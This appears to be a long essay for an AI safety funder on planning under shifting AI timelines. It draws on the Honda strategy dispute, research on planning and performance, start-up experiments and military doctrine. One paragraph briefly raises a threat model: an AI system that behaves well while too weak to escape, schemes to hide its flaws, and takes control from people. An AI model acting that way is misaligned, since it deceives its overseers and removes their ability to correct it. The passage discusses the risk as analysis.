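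If advanced AI arrives earlier than a plan assumes, the steps scheduled last may never happen. If a treaty campaign expects AI in 2031 and it arrives in 2028, the campaign may have built a coalition and drafted a text but never reached a vote. Forecasts also change too quickly for anyone to keep rewriting the schedule. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. A campaign that followed his forecast would have cut two years from its schedule in about eight months.

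AI 2040: Plan A proposes a deal that begins in 2029, but its authors now expect AI to replace human researchers two years before then. They still want an agreement, but now say that ideally the whole industry would pause first. They can keep that aim because companies can pause without waiting for an election or a treaty. It makes sense for other plans, too, to move up any steps that would still work if the rest never happened.

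Doing everything earlier also has drawbacks. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without a transformation, many people will treat the warnings as discredited, because journalists reported AI 2027 as a firm prediction. A funder that had spent all its money by then would also have nothing left for 2035. Acting too late would probably be worse than either, but only if the early spending achieves something.

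### Which problems can wait for better AI

If very capable AI is coming soon, people could also leave some problems for it to solve. Some who expect superintelligence would leave it almost all of them. They think everything depends on alignment, because safe superintelligent systems could solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

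They accept that later systems could help with many of these decisions. But some problems will arise, and some opportunities will disappear, before that help is available. Actions taken now can also affect how soon decision-makers get such help and whether they use it. This limits Ord's nearsightedness argument, since waiting for a clearer view is useful only if the decision can still be made afterward.

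Defence against dangerous technologies may not be able to wait for help from AI. For example, AI could help someone design a biological weapon before anyone trusts an AI system to organise the defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest preparations that don't require superintelligence, such as installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens.

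Rules on who controls armies and police also have an early deadline. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. If a ruler replaced those people with machines trained to obey one person, that check would disappear. A legislature can ban such machines while humans still staff the army, but once the machines have taken over, it might have nobody to enforce the ban.

A lead in economic growth can also close off opportunities, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates with a toy model. In the model, the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), so its growth keeps speeding up, and one of two countries is one unit of time ahead of the other. The leader's economy is then e^(2t + 1) times as large as the other's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2, although the gap in time never changes. The country behind has the most bargaining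 power at the start, so an agreement to share the benefits is much easier to reach then.

The same applies in space, where the resources are far larger. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built the first large industry elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate the others without attacking them. Other star systems may be easy to defend once settled, which could make the first division of them permanent. Clear international rules would make other countries more likely to stop an exclusive claim while they still could. A temporary ban on exclusive claims would be enough for now, and negotiators could settle the final division once better advice was available.

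Some of the work on the moral status of AI systems can also wait. Later systems might make progress on whether digital minds are conscious, so that question can be left to them. But companies are already deciding how their models talk about themselves, and they have a commercial reason to train them to deny having feelings. If they do so for years, people will have less reason to trust what later models say about whether they have feelings.

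Enforcing treaties, on the other hand, may become easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI systems could one day police an agreement that neither side trusts the other to keep, though the same technology could bind both sides to a bad agreement forever. The treaty campaign could therefore leave parts of its enforcement scheme for later and focus on getting governments to accept a limit.

Most of this work is useful only if people keep control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance of that is 10 per cent will reasonably put nearly everything into raising it, while someone who thinks it is 80 per cent has good reason to want a few of the fifty experts working on military and space law from their first day.

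## Business case histories: Ansoff, Mintzberg and the Honda dispute

Changing markets present companies with a milder version of the problem that shifting AI forecasts create for planners. Since the 1960s, business scholars have argued over whether companies should plan for these changes in advance or learn as they go. Much of the argument has been about how the Japanese company Honda came to lead the American motorcycle market.

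### Ansoff's planning

Igor Ansoff worked at the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation before he became a professor, and he said his 1965 book *Corporate Strategy* codified what he had learned in practice. Under his method, managers set objectives, forecast how close the existing business would come to meeting them, and measured the gap. They then listed new products, markets and acquisitions that might close the gap and checked how well each would fit the firm's strengths and its other businesses. If nothing closed the gap, they lowered the objectives.

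This appealed to large firms that were moving into industries their executives did not know. It replaced hunches with a sequence of questions that a planning staff could work through and senior managers could check. It also suited much of the 1960s, when stable conditions made forecasts more reliable.

Henry Mintzberg, who became the best-known critic of planning, began as an admirer. In recollections that Puyt and Antoniou published in *Perspectives in Strategy* (2026), he says he wanted to generalise Ansoff's model for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He offered to try it on the business school there, but the dean declined.

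### Mintzberg's categories

Mintzberg calls what an organisation's leaders set out to do its intended strategy. The part they carry out is deliberate strategy, and the part they drop is unrealised strategy. Emergent strategy forms without the leaders intending it. Realised strategy is what the organisation actually did, which combines deliberate and emergent strategy.

Suppose the funder intends to run a treaty campaign and train experts in Washington and Brussels. It runs the campaign but never opens the Brussels office. Meanwhile, officials keep asking its staff for help testing AI models, and after three years the staff are specialists in testing. The campaign was deliberate, the Brussels office was unrealised, and the testing work was emergent. A deliberate strategy can still fail, because "deliberate" means only that people did what they intended, whatever the results.

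Mintzberg's main charge is that formal planning separates thinking from acting. Planners at headquarters rely on figures and miss what salespeople and engineers learn from customers. According to Thinkers50's *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning*, he argued that relying on figures skews their choices, since cost cuts are easier to measure than design improvements. He also thought that formal procedures can only rearrange existing categories. His favourite counterexample is IKEA, which turned to flat-pack furniture after a worker took the legs off a table to fit it into his car and somebody realised that customers would have to do the same.

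Mintzberg did not want to abolish planning. He thought planners could spot promising strategies that had emerged elsewhere in the company and help managers expand them. He wrote in 1987 that a company relying entirely on emergent strategy would have no control over its direction. In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Mintzberg (2014) reports asking dozens of groups of managers what had become of their companies' strategies from five years earlier. A few said the company had carried out its strategy, a few said its actions had little to do with the strategy, and most said the truth was somewhere in between. This is weak evidence, because "in between" covers nearly everything, but it suggests that few companies resemble either extreme.

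### The exchange of 1990 and 1991

In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) attacked the assumptions behind most advice on strategy. One was that strategy should come from conscious thought, chiefly by the chief executive, who matches the firm's strengths to external threats and opportunities. Mintzberg objected that people often learn what their firm is good at only by trying things.

Ansoff replied in 1991 as a "40-year card carrying member" of one of the schools Mintzberg was consigning to obscurity. He complained that Mintzberg gave little evidence for his own claims. He also argued that trial and error suits only environments that change gradually enough for a firm to adjust after each step. He said his own approach had developed since 1965 and now covered the skills and processes a firm needs to make a strategy work.

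Mintzberg's answer, *Learning 1, Planning 0*, relied heavily on the example of Honda, whose managers had succeeded in America with a small motorcycle they had not expected to sell there. Mintzberg argued that a proper planning process would have ruled it out at the start. He accepted that formal planning was useful, but only after people had learned what worked.

The two men also disagreed about when each method works. Mintzberg thought planning flourished in stable times, while Ansoff thought trial and error worked only when change was slow. Both could be right, because surprises ruin forecasts and fast change leaves no time for a second attempt. AI may bring both surprises and fast change, which would make either method risky.

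Looking back on the dispute in April 2025, Mintzberg still held that analysis can feed into a strategy but cannot produce one. His evidence by then included about fifteen studies of how organisations' strategies had developed. He did not remember the broader approach that Ansoff had described in his reply. He also gave Ansoff much of the credit for bringing Europe's strategy scholars together, which led to the field's main society and journal. At their last public debate, Ansoff, who had Alzheimer's disease, had attacked him bitterly, and Mintzberg had discarded his prepared remarks and paid tribute to Ansoff.

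### Rival histories of Honda

In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reported to the British government on the collapse of the country's motorcycle industry. In six years British makers' share of the American market for medium and large motorcycles had fallen from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, while Honda's had reached 43 per cent. BCG argued that Honda's huge sales in Japan made each motorcycle cheaper to build, which let the company charge low prices and sell even more. Honda then did the same with one size of motorcycle after another.

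BCG had no figures for Honda's costs, so it inferred them from Honda's prices, as Mair notes in *Learning from Japan* (1999), a critical review of the dispute. Its report also included only two short passages about how Honda entered the American market. Business schools then turned the report into teaching cases that made the entry look like a clear and logical strategy.

Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed the Honda managers who had opened the American branch in 1959. In Pascale's 1984 account, their leader, Kihachiro Kawashima, said they had no strategy "other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". They had a budget of $1 million and a first stock of about 300 motorcycles, divided equally among four models. They expected the larger models to sell, but American riders wore them out. Clutches failed, oil leaked, and Kawashima had to recall the motorcycles.

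That left the 50cc Super Cub. The managers rode it themselves, and it attracted attention. They sold it through sporting goods shops and other unusual outlets. American Honda's sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965.

C.K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel gave a third version. In *The Core Competence of the Corporation* (1990), they told executives that their job was to identify and cultivate the few deep skills that make growth possible. Their later book identified Honda's skill as making engines, which the company carried from motorcycles into cars, lawn mowers and generators. Mair objects that cars and motorcycles have always brought in more than 90 per cent of Honda's sales, so the only transfer that mattered was from motorcycles to cars. If engines were decisive, Honda should also have gained on Toyota at home. But its share of the Japanese vehicle market was 9 per cent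 in both 1970 and 1990, while Toyota's rose from 27 to 32 per cent.

Later research suggests that Pascale's version is also too simple. According to one history that Mair cites, Takeo Fujisawa, who ran Honda's business side, intended from the outset for the Super Cub to play a major part in Honda's push into America. Honda had also sold an earlier small motorcycle through Japanese bicycle shops, so it already had experience with unusual outlets.

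Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, in *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (2016), describe a decision that fits neither planning nor opportunism. In 1960, while Kawashima was struggling to sell motorcycles, a department store offered to take 650 Super Cubs a year. He refused without consulting his superiors in Japan. One of them, Fujisawa, had avoided large distributors in Japan because they could switch to a rival's products, and Kawashima later said he had always asked himself what Fujisawa would do. Nobody had ordered Kawashima to refuse, but he was following what he took to be Fujisawa's intentions. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron therefore conclude that Mintzberg's categories do not fit this case.

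### What the participants concluded in 1996

Mintzberg brought several of the participants together in a journal forum, *The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (1996). One of them, Richard Rumelt, was a strategy professor who had written a teaching case based on BCG's report. He thought the evidence from BCG and from Prahalad and Hamel could not show that Honda had intended its strategy, and that Pascale's evidence could not rule out a coherent logic behind two decades of expansion.

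Michael Goold, who had helped write BCG's report, said it was meant to tell the British government what its manufacturers could do next, not to explain how Honda formed its strategy. He argued that advice to try out new models and build on whatever sold was no use to an industry that was almost bankrupt. He admitted that BCG's analysis had not produced a workable answer either. He thought analysis was good for testing strategies but not for inventing them, and he wanted to combine the two approaches.

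Mintzberg still thought BCG had misled managers, because readers would infer that Honda had succeeded through clever analysis in an office. He advised managers to put themselves where the market could surprise them, as Kawashima's team did by riding their own motorcycles, but denied that he was recommending random experiments.

Rumelt also tells a story against himself in *Why love leaders need to remain flexible vulnerable and open to new ideas* (2010). He says his 1977 exam asked MBA students whether Honda should enter the global car business, and anyone who answered yes failed, because the market was saturated, the competitors were efficient, and Honda had little experience and no dealers. Honda entered anyway, and in 1985 his wife was driving one of its cars. The story is a good warning against confident analysis, but it doesn't show that the students who answered no misjudged the odds,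 since a decision can succeed even if the odds were poor when it was made.

### What one contested case can establish

If Pascale's witnesses were right, Honda succeeded without having planned what it would sell, to whom, or through which shops. That would disprove the claim that success always requires a detailed plan, but one case can't show how often improvisation works.

Scholars study Honda because it succeeded, and choosing cases this way can badly distort their conclusions. Suppose 900 firms enter a foreign market by trial and error and 18 succeed, while 100 firms follow a detailed plan and 6 succeed. Three quarters of the 24 winners improvised, so a researcher who interviewed only winners would probably recommend improvising. Yet the planners succeeded three times as often, at 6 per cent against 2 per cent. Statistical tests across many organisations can include the failures that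 a study of one successful firm leaves out.

Interviews held decades later also have problems. Kawashima told Pascale that the department store Sears had approached him. His assistant remembered only Montgomery Ward, and Kawashima later named both. Their memories of what they had intended in 1959 are unlikely to be more reliable. Successful managers may also enjoy telling a story of luck and determination, just as consultants enjoy finding their own theory at work. BCG's consultants attributed Honda's success to scale in 1975, to the speed of its new products in 1990 and to its skill at managing dealers in 1992, so the case is a poor test of any of these theories.

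Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, concludes that there is no true story and no point in looking for one. He takes the lesson to be that a firm with a distinctive capability, innovative products and the right distribution can do extremely well, whether by planning or by luck. That is useful to someone deciding what capabilities to build, but a funder deciding how much to plan needs to know whether the success came from planning or luck.

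### Mistakes that an organisation can see and survive

Even if the Super Cub's American success was an accident, Honda could exploit it only because the company already had the engineering capacity. By 1959 it was the largest motorcycle producer in the world. It had a small, reliable machine ready to sell, engineers who could repair its larger motorcycles, and a new factory on the way that could produce Super Cubs cheaply and in large numbers. A firm with the same luck but no factory could not have kept up with demand.

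Much of the Kawashima team's capacity to improvise in Los Angeles came from deliberate choices Honda had made in Japan. Fujisawa had asked for a small mass-market motorcycle in 1956, while competitors were concentrating on larger ones, and he had the factory built with international sales in mind. He also chose America over the Asian markets that Kawashima had recommended.

Honda's mistakes in America were also easy to see and survivable. Customers complained about leaking oil within months, and the recall involved a small number of machines. By 1966 Honda had made a much larger mistake by leaving the Super Cub's design unchanged for too long. Monthly sales had averaged 20,000 in 1965, but by autumn 1966 the company expected to sell only 2,000 in November. Fujisawa got more credit from the bank, slowed production and ordered new models. Sales recovered, led by larger motorcycles like those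 the team had first expected to sell.

Honda may have noticed this problem sooner because it had stopped supplying its dealers on credit, again following Fujisawa's example in Japan. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron suggest that dealers who paid in advance ordered only what they thought they could sell, so unsold motorcycles piled up in Honda's own warehouses, where managers could see them. They infer this from the incentives and have no direct evidence, but an organisation can take steps to make its errors show up early.

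The British manufacturers had less room for error because they could not afford a failed model. Honda itself nearly went bankrupt in 1954 after expanding quickly with products that did not sell. If it had, nobody would have asked its managers to explain its success.

With catastrophic risks, people may not survive a mistake or notice it quickly. If a company deploys an AI system that takes control from people, it cannot recall the system and release a better one. The scheming that Hobbhahn's plan tries to rule out would also hide the mistake. Small failures can teach people about large ones only if the two are alike. A clutch that fails in Los Angeles will probably fail in Chicago too, but an AI system that behaves well while it is too weak to escape may behave differently once it is strong enough. Trial and error is therefore a dangerous way to find out whether such a system is safe to deploy,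 so its developer needs to decide beforehand what evidence would be good enough.

AI safety organisations can recover more easily from most of their mistakes. If a training course is badly designed or a research project leads nowhere, they lose time and money and can try something else. More often, the problem is that mistakes take years to show. The funder might wait five years to learn whether its fifty experts have any influence, by which time it will have paid for all of them. It could instead place ten in government offices for six months and see how many offices ask to keep them.

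## Measured effects of planning in firms, public bodies and start-ups

Researchers have looked beyond single cases such as Honda's by comparing large numbers of organisations that plan to different degrees. Since 2016, business scholars have also run experiments with start-ups. Organisations that plan more tend to do slightly better, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from planning.

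### The average correlation

A typical study measures how much each organisation plans and how well it performs, then calculates the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together exactly. A meta-analysis pools many such studies. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (Boyd, 1991) pooled 29 samples with 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (Miller and Cardinal, 1994) pooled 26 studies and found that firms that planned more tended to have higher growth and profits. This link was about as strong in turbulent surroundings as in stable ones, which counts against both Ansoff and Mintzberg, who each thought the other's approach worked only when change was slow. Miller and Cardinal attributed most of the disagreement among earlier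 studies to differences in research methods.

Small firms show a similar pattern. In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) found that business planning was beneficial overall, but the benefit varied significantly with the firm's age and the surrounding culture. They recommended planning and learning at the same time.

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) also covers public bodies, which appear in 15 of its 31 studies. Most of the studies measured how formal the planning was, meaning whether an organisation analysed itself and its surroundings, set goals and wrote plans to meet them. The pooled correlation between planning and performance was 0.23. George and colleagues call this moderate, but differences in planning account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in performance.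 If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, an organisation that plans more than average has about a 57 per cent chance of performing better than average.

The measured effect of planning depends heavily on what researchers count as performance. For American private firms whose data all came from one source, the estimated effect of formal planning is about 0.42 on effectiveness (achieving the organisation's goals) and only 0.06 on efficiency. The effectiveness figure may be partly circular, because an organisation without stated goals can't report that it met them, and one with modest goals can meet them easily. Planning that involved many stakeholders had a significantly weaker link with performance than formal planning did.

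### Why the correlation may mislead

Success may lead to planning, since prosperous firms can afford planning staff. Suppose planning has no effect, but 55 of 100 prosperous firms plan and only 32 of 100 struggling firms do. The correlation between planning and prosperity would then be 0.23, the same as the pooled estimate. Good managers could also produce the correlation if they plan more and run their firms better.

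The same person often reports on both planning and results, and someone proud of an organisation may rate both generously. George and colleagues found that 24 of the 31 studies used data from a single source. Effects were about 0.16 lower in studies that used more than one source.

Managers' reports about planning can also be wrong. In *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) asked 113 large American manufacturers whether they regularly made a formal corporate plan. Seventy said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups earned similar returns on capital. But interviewers had also visited the companies' offices and collected over 500 items of information about how they planned. On that evidence, several of the 70 did not really plan at the corporate level, and even more had plans with little strategy in them.

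Capon and colleagues found differences in returns when they sorted the firms by what their plans contained. The 24 firms whose headquarters and divisions both planned long-term resource allocation earned an average return of 12.0 per cent between 1977 and 1981. Another 11, whose plans were little more than divisional budgets, averaged 9.2 per cent. The seven firms with no long-term plans averaged 13.2 per cent, or 10.4 per cent without one very successful firm. Mismeasuring planning can therefore hide a real relationship as well as create a false one.

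The same study avoided another common fault, surveying only firms that still exist. It followed its firms until 1991, by which time about 69 per cent of those with strategic plans had survived, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. However, it counted a firm as surviving only if it remained independent, so it did not distinguish a profitable sale to a competitor from a bankruptcy. Capon and colleagues concluded that strategic planning can improve performance but that firms can succeed without it.

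Journals also prefer to publish studies that find an effect. *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), a conference paper, pooled 39 studies of 5,223 firms and found that planners did better by 0.257 standard deviations, roughly a correlation of 0.13. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced the difference to 0.109, or a correlation of about 0.05, with a margin of error that included zero. George and colleagues ran two tests for this bias on their own data, and one detected it. They still concluded that opposition to strategic planning "is not supported by empirical evidence". That conclusion is too strong, because publication bias may account for half the correlation. They also called for experiments to establish cause and effect.

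### Planning when conditions change

In 1999, Brews and Hunt tried to settle the dispute between Ansoff, who favoured planning, and Mintzberg, who favoured learning, by analysing the planning practices of 656 firms. They found that good planning combined formal plans with step-by-step adjustment, especially in unstable conditions. Firms needed formal plans as much in unstable conditions as in stable ones, but those in unstable conditions had much better planning skills and changed their plans more readily.

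They also found no link between planning and a firm's results in the market until the firm had planned formally for at least four years. One explanation is that planning takes years to learn. Another is that firms with poor results give up planning, so those still planning in the fourth year are mostly successful.

*Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments* (Brews and Purohit, 2007), a later survey of 886 firms, found that firms in less stable conditions plan more. The increase was strongest in planning that encourages new ideas and in planning where people keep revising the plan as they learn. This describes how firms respond to instability, and the response may or may not work.

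There is some evidence against very detailed plans. *Long Live the Plan-Or Should It?* (1996) found signs that detailed strategic plans hurt performance in a business simulation with changing conditions. Frequent changes of plan also seemed to hurt performance, so the harm didn't come only from sticking to plans for too long. *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of small groups, found that performance was more strongly linked to the quality of planning than to the quantity. The correlation with quality was 0.40 in studies large enough to give reliable results and 0.16 in the others. Publication bias usually makes correlations larger in small studies, so it probably doesn't explain this link, though many of the studies relied on team members' self-reports.

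None of this research compares a detailed plan with adaptive capacity. A firm that reviews its surroundings every year, considers several options and rewrites its plan scores high on planning, and it could score equally high on adaptability.

### Training founders to test a theory

Random assignment avoids reverse causation, because a founder's earlier success can't affect which group they join. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, gave ten training sessions to the founders of 116 Italian start-ups. Everyone learned how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. A randomly chosen half also learned to work like scientists, by building a theory that predicted how their idea would perform and then testing it rigorously, while the others followed their intuition.

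For example, both groups learned to use a one-page chart of a business's customers, costs, income and other elements. The control group used it to get an overview. The treatment group had to explain why those elements together would create value for customers, and then derive hypotheses that could turn out to be false. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using the same planning tools, and it can't show what happens to founders who don't plan.

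Innovation Growth Lab, which supports and catalogues such trials, reports that 49 per cent of the founders with scientific training moved to a different idea at least once in the first nine months, compared with 21 per cent of the others. In the first group, 40 per cent gave up their project, compared with 35 per cent in the second, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance.

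The researchers then repeated the training in Milan, Turin and London. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pooled all four trials. The table gives the estimated effect of the training, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Change in share who stopped their project | Change in average revenue |
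|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The effect on stopping is the firmest result. It is in the same direction in every trial, and it is large, since 34 per cent of all founders stopped within the period. Those with scientific training also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier. Camuffo and colleagues consider this a benefit, because founders who abandon a poor idea can use their time and money for something better. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned, and some may have been good.

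The revenue result is weaker than it looks from its p-value. Many of the firms earned nothing, while one earned €1.49 million. Whichever group that firm was in, it raised the group's average by nearly €4,000, more than half of the reported gain. Across all 759 firms, the simple correlation between training and revenue was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance without the paper's statistical adjustments. Innovation Growth Lab reports that in one trial of this training, the trained firms had slightly higher revenue for a while, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

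The first trial had suggested that founders with scientific training change direction more often. In the larger, pooled sample, both groups made about the same average number of major changes to the product or its intended customers, but founders with scientific training were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

### A specific theory and a readiness to drop it

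One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a particular problem, so a product should sell better when its advertisement presents it as a solution and leaves out the technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others in the ordinary way. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

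His theory was specific enough for him to know what result would count against it. If both kinds of card had sold equally well, he would have had a reason to change his approach. A founder who only hopes that customers will like the product can explain away almost any sales figure. Detail in a theory makes it easier to change course, whereas a detailed list of dates and tasks may only make a project harder to stop.

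Camuffo and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A founder commits to an idea if its estimated chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder moves to another idea that looks likely to pass, or stops if there isn't one. Having a theory helps founders rank their ideas, so they try the best ones first and have less reason to keep switching. It also makes them more aware that they could be wrong, so they raise the threshold and stop more often. The model fits the data, but the researchers built it after seeing the results and haven't tested it directly.

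It is also unclear how much the founders' thinking changed. Research assistants interviewed them about every four weeks and rated how scientifically they made decisions on a scale from 0 to 5. The training raised the average rating by only 0.32 points. If the training affected stopping only through this rating, a one-point increase would raise the chance of stopping by 28 percentage points. The effect may be that strong, or the training may have influenced founders in ways the rating didn't measure.

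The funder could use this method for the ten experts it places in government offices for six months. It might theorise that officials neglect AI because they have nobody to explain it to them. If so, offices with an expert should begin to consult that person on real decisions about AI. The funder could decide beforehand to end the programme if fewer than four of the ten offices do so. This is a better test than counting how many offices ask to keep their expert, since an office might want to keep a capable colleague it uses for unrelated work.

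### How many independent tests there have been

Several trials have tested the training, but much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, whose programme, *A Scientific Approach to Innovation Management*, lists six randomised trials. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of the first trial, the 2024 paper. That paper shares three authors with the original and includes the original 116 firms in its pooled results.

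Newer papers may add less new evidence than they seem to. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, studied 382 entrepreneurs from two trials, the same number as in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial combined. Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in *What Happens When Entrepreneurs Think Like Scientists*, reports that founders with the training increasingly recruit people with managerial backgrounds and rely less on technical co-founders and personal contacts. That study covers 132 start-ups, the same number as the Turin trial. If these are the same firms, the papers add detail about the original experiments but don't provide new tests of whether the training works.

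The researchers avoided some of the faults in the older literature. They registered all four trials publicly, which makes disappointing results harder to hide, and kept the data on founders who gave up, so the results don't describe only survivors. But founders reported their own revenue by telephone, and the interviews continued for at most 16 months, or nine in London.

### Organisations without sales figures

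The founder with the memory cards could count his sales within weeks, but a group trying to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether it made a difference. Safety organisations can still state a theory and choose a test, but the test will usually measure an intermediate step, such as whether officials consult the experts. If that step has little to do with the final goal, even a rigorous test could lead the organisation to drop a good project or continue a useless one.

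Closing a project may also do more harm in AI safety than in business. If a start-up founder gives up a good idea, somebody else will probably sell something similar, but if the only team working on treaty verification gives up after a discouraging year, there may be nobody to replace it when governments become interested. The training's clearest effect is that people stop projects more often, so a funder should check whether anyone else is doing the work before adopting it.

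Public bodies are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also have no profits. George and colleagues found no significant difference between the public and private sectors in how strongly planning correlated with performance, though the estimated correlation was slightly higher for public bodies. But a transit agency can count its passengers every month. Planning probably helps a safety organisation meet targets it can count, such as experts trained or tests published, but the organisation could meet all of them without making AI any safer.

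The evidence applies less directly to the treaty campaign, which depends on many organisations and governments working towards one goal. George and colleagues found no studies of planning in such arrangements. They name this as one of the main gaps in the research, because critics expect planning to fail in just these cases.

Safety organisations would also find it hard to produce better evidence. The first Milan trial, with 116 firms, was too small to detect an effect on closures that became clear with 759. A funder with a few dozen grantees could randomly assign some to training like Camuffo's, but it would probably learn only whether the training changed how they made decisions, not whether it improved their results.

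If Brews and Hunt are right that formal planning takes four years to show any benefit, an organisation that adopts it now would see none until the end of 2030, by which time many forecasters expect AI to have transformed its work. By contrast, the founders in the Italian trials began to make different decisions within months of a short course.

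## Military doctrine on plans and initiative

Armies spend years preparing for wars that may never come, so, like AI safety organisations, they seldom learn whether their preparations work. People arguing about planning often quote two military sayings. The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy comes from Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857, and the saying that plans are worthless but planning is everything comes from Dwight Eisenhower. Both men planned in great detail, and both meant something narrower than the popular versions suggest.

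### Moltke's train tables

In an 1871 essay on strategy, Moltke wrote that a plan cannot reach with certainty past "the first contact with the main hostile force" (as translated on the quotations site WIST), because winning or losing a battle changes the situation too much for anyone to foresee what follows. Everything before the first battle can still be planned, and Moltke planned it down to the hour.

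Between 1867 and 1870, Moltke's staff cut the time needed to assemble the army on the French frontier from over four weeks to three, according to Weapons and Warfare. Moltke's *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* describes tables that gave each body of troops its starting point, hour of departure, refreshment stops and destination. When war came, the king only had to sign the order. Two weeks later, 300,000 men stood on or beyond the Rhine. Beyond the frontier, Moltke planned little more than that the armies would aim for Paris and attack the enemy wherever they found him, while staying close enough together to outnumber him.

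The French also had a plan, which was to cross the Rhine quickly and separate the south German states from Prussia. It required them to mass their army in Alsace, but the railways could carry only 100,000 men to Strasbourg, and another 150,000 had to get off at Metz. Regiments left before their reservists arrived, and the depots often did not know where to send the stragglers. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. The government finally left the troops to improvise, but they lacked the supplies and information they needed to do so.

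Moltke is a biased witness to his own success. According to the preface to his history, he said it was a duty never to damage the prestige of the army's heroes. His armies were also larger, with 384,000 men against about 300,000, so good timetables don't fully explain his success. The two sides' preparations are still useful to compare, because Moltke planned what he controlled, while the French plan depended on a troop concentration that their railways could not achieve.

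Moltke also prepared the people who would have to decide what to do once the plan no longer applied. In an 1890 letter that Wilkinson prints in *The Brain of an Army*, he agreed that nobody can improvise a general staff when war breaks out, and that its officers have to work with the troops in peacetime and gain the confidence of their future commander.

### Eisenhower's audience

Eisenhower made his remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything" as president on 14 November 1957, a date the Eisenhower Library confirms. He said he had heard it long before in the army, and Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) found a similar line in a 1950 letter in which he credited it to "a very successful soldier".

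*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Eisenhower says that emergencies are by definition unexpected, and so will not happen the way anyone has planned. Before the First World War, the army's staff college at Leavenworth set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to study places where they believed Americans would never fight, and switched to maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower said that the first step in an emergency is to discard the old plans and start again, but that people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently.

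Eisenhower's listeners belonged to the National Defense Executive Reserve, which he had created by *Executive Order 10660* (1956). The Reserve trained people from business and government to fill executive posts in Washington during an emergency, but did not let them advise on current government business. The funder's fifty policy experts are similar to these reservists, except that the reservists had a legal basis for being called up and trained for particular assignments. A funder that wants its experts to be useful in a crisis could try to arrange such a basis with governments beforehand.

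A city planner who had also worked in military planning reposted Quote Investigator's history of the saying but disagreed with the saying itself. Armed forces keep contingency plans for almost everything, rehearse them in exercises and adapt them when a crisis approaches. The planner contrasted the two American invasions of Iraq, which followed years of planning and went well, with the occupation, which went terribly. The 1944 Normandy landings, which Eisenhower himself commanded, support the objection because they depended on a detailed timetable for thousands of ships that had to be worked out beforehand.

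### How mission command works

Modern armies have tried to turn Moltke's approach into a method. The U.S. Army's current doctrine on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), traces the idea to reforms that followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena. Prussian officers had realised that the commander on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff.

The commander first states the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about, together called the commander's intent. Suppose a general tells a colonel to capture a bridge by Thursday so that supply trucks can reach the far bank. The general provides the troops, ammunition and information for the job, warns of known hazards, and says which decisions only the general may make. The colonel then chooses how to do it. If the enemy blows up the bridge on Wednesday but a ford upstream is usable, the colonel should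 seize the ford without waiting for new orders. A colonel told only to capture the bridge would not know that the ford was an acceptable substitute.

The colonel should also know what the general's superior is trying to achieve, because American doctrine asks subordinates to understand the intent two levels up. If that superior has cancelled the advance, capturing the ford is pointless. While the colonel deals with the river, the general plans later moves, including alternatives in case the crossing fails. The general remains responsible for the result, since a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility.

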